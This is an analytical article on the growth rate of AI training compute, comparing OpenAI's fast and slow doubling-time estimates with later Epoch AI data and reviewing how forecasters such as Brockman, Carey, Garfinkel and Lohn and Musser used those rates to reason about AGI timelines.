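| OpenAI, 2018 post | 2012–2018 | 15 prominent, compute-heavy systems | 3.4 | 11.5× |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 1959–2012 | 11 older systems added to the chart | about 24 | 1.4× |
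| Lyzhov | 2018–2020 | Largest systems | more than 24 | under 1.4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | 19 milestone systems | 21.3 | 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2012–2022 | 91 milestone systems | 5.7 | 4.3× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Sept 2012–Dec 2017 | 31 milestone systems | 3.7 | 9.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Sept 2015–2022 | 16 large-scale models | 9.9 | 2.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–May 2024 | Notable models | 5.9 | 4.1× |
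| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2010–May 2024 | Frontier models (top ten) | 5.0 | 5.3× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018–May 2024 | Frontier models without two AlphaGo systems | 5.8 | 4.2× |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018–May 2024 | Frontier models with both AlphaGo systems | 7.0 | 3.3× |
| Epoch AI, current list | 2010–Sept 2025 | 428 notable models | 5.4 | 4.7× |
| Epoch AI, Nov 2026 | 2020–2026 | Frontier language models (top five) | 5.2 | 5× |

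## How the two rates were used in arguments about AI timelines

Some people took the fast rate as a reason to expect very capable AI soon. Others expected growth to return to the slow rate once developers could no longer keep raising their spending so quickly. People first made these arguments in 2018, in response to OpenAI's original post. The addendum had not yet been published, so they used the 3.5-month doubling time and treated Moore's law as the normal rate without any data on AI before 2012.

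### Brockman's case for near-term AGI

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and later one of the addendum's four authors, presented the trend to the US Congress in June 2018. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he gave reasons why artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive sooner than most people expected. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

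Brockman argued that AI progress depends on algorithms, data and compute, and that data and compute were quickly ceasing to limit it. Compute had grown 300,000-fold in six years. It could also make up for a shortage of data, since a developer with enough computers can simulate a robot and generate as many training examples as needed. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups building AI computers, mostly with proven technology, so Brockman expected the growth to continue. He thought it unwise to be too confident about whether AGI would also need a breakthrough in algorithms or hardware.

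His written forecast was only that "substantial increases in compute" would be possible each year for at least five years. At the hearing he went further, saying that OpenAI expected the trend itself to last another five years with existing hardware technology (quoted in Carey 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*). Doubling every 3.5 months for five years would have multiplied compute by about 145,000. Epoch AI later measured growth of 4.2-fold a year for frontier models, or about 1,300-fold over five years, so his written forecast was right but his spoken one was about 100 times too high.

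The U.S. House of Representatives transcript also records a challenge to the inference from compute to AGI. Asked why he differed from a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Brockman answered that the trend did not mean AGI would come soon, only that nobody could rule it out. The GAO's witness, Dr. Persons, replied that many experts were mildly sceptical, because human intelligence is hard to imitate when nobody has properly defined it. Neither had a way to infer a level of ability from an amount of compute. Brockman's modest conclusion did not need one, and it would have held even if compute had grown much more slowly.

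### Carey on cost and the brain

Ryan Carey attempted that conversion in July 2018, after asking how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. With a 3.5-month doubling time, compute rises tenfold in a little under a year, while the price of an operation had been falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey therefore calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

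The calculation contains a small slip. Compute was rising by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, which is one order every 0.97 years. Carey's footnote subtracts the annual fall in price from 0.97 instead of 1.03. The correct range is 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings each limit forward by a few months:

| Most that anyone would spend on one experiment | Carey's limit (years) | Corrected limit (years) |
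|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, about the largest company research budgets | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 |
| $200 billion, or 1 per cent of US GDP | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 |
| $200 billion, with special hardware that makes compute 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 |

The 1 per cent is roughly what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Carey concluded that the trend would end within 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy began to grow tenfold a year.

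Carey correctly treated these as upper limits, but the trend ended long before anyone reached them. Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3, in 2020, cost about as much as Carey thought AlphaGo Zero had. Developers fell behind the trend while spending perhaps a two-thousandth of what the largest companies could have afforded, so the cost argument was sound but does not explain when growth slowed.

Carey then asked which milestones the trend would reach before it ended. The main one was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. An AI with that much compute, and a learning algorithm and data as good as a person's, should be able to learn what an 18-year-old can. A second milestone allowed for AI learning more slowly than people do. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour a game.

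| Milestone | pfs-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 18 years of a brain, Moravec's estimate | 200 | 2 × 10^22 |
| 18 years of a brain, median estimate | 7 million | 6 × 10^26 |
| 300 years of a brain, median estimate | 100 million | 9 × 10^27 |
| 18 years of a brain, simulated down to its metabolism | 7 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^33 |
| The evolution of nervous systems | 3 × 10^21 to 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |

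AlphaGo Zero, at 1,860 pfs-days, had already passed the lowest of these. If the trend held, the largest run would pass the median 18-year estimate within 3.5 years and the 300-year one about 14 months later. Simulating evolution would remain out of reach for many decades. Carey guessed that AGI would be easier than simulating evolution, since human designers supply most of the algorithm, but he did not know whether it would come before or after the 300-year milestone.

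Compute estimates for a single brain differ by a factor of more than 10^11. A fast trend makes such uncertainty seem less important than it is, because a tenfold error in a milestone moves its date by only about a year at the modern rate, compared with 6.6 years at a two-year doubling time.

A reply from March 2019, *On AI and Compute*, defended the lower estimates of the brain's computation. It argued that forecasts should use the amount of useful computation a brain performs, which is far less than a detailed simulation of its cells would require. At 10^16 operations per second, 18 years of brain activity is roughly 10^25 FLOP. The writer expected a project of that size within five years even if the trend slowed. GPT-4 exceeded that amount in 2023 but could not do most economically valuable work. This does not refute Carey, who had assumed an algorithm as efficient as the brain's, but it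 shows how heavily the argument depends on that assumption. One commenter had already objected that training a neural network is more like the evolution that equips a child to learn than like a childhood.

### Garfinkel's reversal

Ben Garfinkel suggested in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, which he revised in February 2019, that the data could equally be a reason to expect AGI later. People could already see what AI systems were able to do, so if the compute behind those systems had grown faster than people realised, each increase had produced less progress than they realised. Such fast growth was also less sustainable, so if compute was one of the main drivers of progress, progress would soon slow, leaving AI at a disappointing level.

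Garfinkel regarded this as the default reading, because people in other fields treat rapidly rising inputs as a bad sign. Drug companies, for example, have spent exponentially more on research while progress on new drugs has held steady.

By the 2018 post's figures, someone who assumed Moore's law would have thought that compute had risen 12-fold over the period, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, when it had actually risen by 5.5 orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase had therefore produced about a fifth of the progress that this person had supposed. This alone doesn't change the forecast, because there were also five times as many tenfold increases per year, and the two corrections cancel out. The outlook worsens only if compute growth slows, so Garfinkel's conclusion depends on Carey's cost argument.

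*On AI and Compute* questioned the assumption that people knew how capable AI was. Its writer treated capability as compute multiplied by algorithm quality. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, either the algorithms are worse than people thought or the systems are more capable. The writer accepted that the first is the natural conclusion, but thought that measurements of capability were too imprecise to rule out the second. A commenter more usefully limited the reversal to people who had extrapolated from visible progress without knowing how fast compute was growing, and who should therefore expect AGI later.

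The reversal is weaker against a forecast based on a threshold, such as Carey's. If a certain amount of compute is nearly enough for human-level AI, faster growth gets there sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten. Garfinkel considered this reply but doubted that anyone could make it convincing. The reply requires a sound estimate of the threshold, growth that lasts long enough to reach it, and a good reason to think that almost nothing but compute is missing. The spread of the brain estimates supports his doubt about the threshold.

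Compute growth slowed, but progress in AI did not slow with it for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Garfinkel had predicted a slowdown "barring any major changes to the status quo", and the shift to reasoning models and reinforcement learning was a major change. The comparison covers only about four years, so it does not show whether progress is now faster than it was while compute doubled every 3.4 months.

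### The slow rate as a fallback

Carey had mentioned in passing that compute growth could follow Moore's law after the fast trend ended. The addendum gave writers a measured rate for AI training compute that they could use instead.

In a 2022 policy brief also called *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser started with both of OpenAI's rates and argued that the faster one could not last. At Google's advertised prices, a pfs-day cost about $450. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest training run would cost as much as the $3.5 billion National Ignition Facility by October 2022, as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

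Cheaper computing would hardly have delayed the point at which the cost of the largest run crossed GDP. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every four years, the crossing would move to November 2026, and with a doubling every two years it would move to May 2027. Even in the second case, the cost of the largest run would double every four months.

Lohn and Musser gave two further limits:

- **Chips.** They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, a run on the trend would need every such chip in the world for three years. Ten times as many chips would delay this by only a year.
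- **Coordination.** The largest models no longer fit on one chip. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from 2021, ran on 4,480 GPUs, with each copy of the model spread over 280 of them. Passing results between so many chips causes traffic jams, which Lohn and Musser called arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

They thought the slowdown might already have begun, since GPT-3 took 3,640 pfs-days when their trend line was at 20,000. A line drawn from AlphaGo Zero reaches about 1.1 million pfs-days by GPT-3's release, which makes the shortfall much larger. Their lower line made the trend seem affordable for longer, which worked against their conclusion.

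The coordination problem proved easier to solve than Lohn and Musser feared. They calculated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 pfs-days, or about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 used about half that much a year later. They were right that growth would slow without stopping, but they did not say how fast it would continue.

Epoch AI tried to answer that in a 2022 projection. It assumed that compute would go on doubling about every six months for a while and then fall back towards its pre-2010 rate, a doubling about every 20 months. The reversion date marks this change. To choose the date, Epoch AI repeated Carey's cost calculation with its own slower growth rate, which makes the money last longer:

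| Scenario | Time for the price of compute to fall tenfold | Fast growth lasts another | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 18 years | 5% |

The change is gradual. In each simulated future, the growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the two rates:

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w)

w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2 × (R − 2022)²))

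Here t is the year and R is the reversion date. The weight w starts at 1 in 2022, when growth is entirely at the fast rate, and falls towards 0. Epoch AI describes w as one half at the reversion date, but the formula gives 0.61. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, compute at that date doubles every 9.6 months, rather than the 11 months an equal blend would give. The printed formula therefore slows growth somewhat later than the description implies.

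Epoch AI compared the simulated futures with Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors. These are six estimates of the compute needed to train a transformative model, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Like Carey's milestones, they are based on the brain and evolution. In the simulations, the largest training run passes the lowest anchor around August 2030, the median anchor (about 2 × 10^34 FLOP) around August 2046, and the highest around May 2072. The 95 per cent interval for the median anchor is June 2039 to July 2060.

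Epoch AI described these as projections rather than predictions, and left out algorithmic progress, which Cotra had included. That omission matters more than the reversion date. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 3.5 each year. If that had applied from 2022 onwards, Epoch AI's central projection would pass the median anchor in about 2031 instead of 2046. This calculation is rough, because nobody knows whether such gains will last or would carry over to a transformative model. But it shows that 2046 is a poor guide to when transformative AI might arrive, because that date accounts only for raw compute.

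### Both rates carried forward to December 2026

One can test the two rates by extending each from AlphaGo Zero to the present. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 pfs-days, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and 110 months have passed since October 2017. Doubling every 24 months gives 4.6 doublings and a training run of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Doubling every 3.4 months gives 32 doublings and about 10^33 FLOP, which would cost more than $4 quadrillion at the price Lohn and Musser used.

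Developers no longer publish their models' training compute. Vladimir Nesov, commenting in a December 2026 discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), supposes that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 was trained with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an outsider's guess, and another company may have trained a larger model. Nesov's figure is about 80 times what the slow rate gives and about a three-millionth of what the fast rate gives.

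The slow rate does this well partly because AlphaGo Zero was such an outlier. Other starting points give different results:

| Starting point | December 2026 at 24 months (FLOP) | December 2026 at 3.4 months (FLOP) | Doubling time needed to reach 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 1.6 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^32 | 10 months |
| Google's translation system (September 2016), 6.8 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^32 | 8 months |
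| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's lower figure of 6.5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 | 4 × 10^30 | 6 months |

From any of these starting points, the fast rate gives an estimate that is too high by a factor of at least 10,000, and the slow rate gives one that is too low by a factor of at least 70. The central projection from Epoch AI's blend is much closer. It implies about 10^27 FLOP for the end of 2026, which is within a factor of four of Nesov's guess.

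### Algorithms and construction times

Even an accurate compute forecast is now a weaker guide to capability than Brockman or Carey assumed. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. By his figure, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Nesov points out that the remaining models could have used more, but a model near the frontier can evidently use less than a fifth of the compute in Carey's median 18-year milestone. Outside estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Nesov, for example, guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models and has since lowered that estimate.

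Kaplan supports the point with figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. Large gains therefore came after pretraining. Those gains also required compute, because reinforcement learning uses it, so models with equal loss may have used different amounts of training compute.

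Algorithms and compute are also hard to separate, since some improvements bring large gains only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design that saves 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 FLOP might save a factor of four at 10^25. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then disappear if runs stopped growing.

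Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which only compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, which is close to a mathematical version of Garfinkel's argument. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows after about 2028, they find that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay is seven years.

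Two of their assumptions are open to doubt. The first is that AI systems cannot speed up AI research without more compute. The second is that the time horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, whereas Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024.

Whether compute growth will slow that much depends partly on how quickly data centres and chip factories can be built. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that larger projects take longer to get from planning to a deployed model. A company can rent $30 million of GPUs almost immediately, but a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors are unlikely to risk hundreds of billions of dollars at once, so they wait to see the returns from each expansion before paying for the next. Epoch AI's best guess was that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the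 time between planning and deployment.

OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected the delays to accumulate from one expansion to the next and push the date to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing 5-fold a year for another year or two if companies devoted a larger share of their hardware to them.

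The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI thought the added delay could be half as long as it had assumed, and xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. But even with the delay, compute would grow much faster than the slow rate. If spending rises from $15 billion to $1 trillion in ten years, it grows about 1.5 times each year. If each dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute every year, as under Moore's law, total compute doubles about every 11 months, roughly twice as fast as in the first era.
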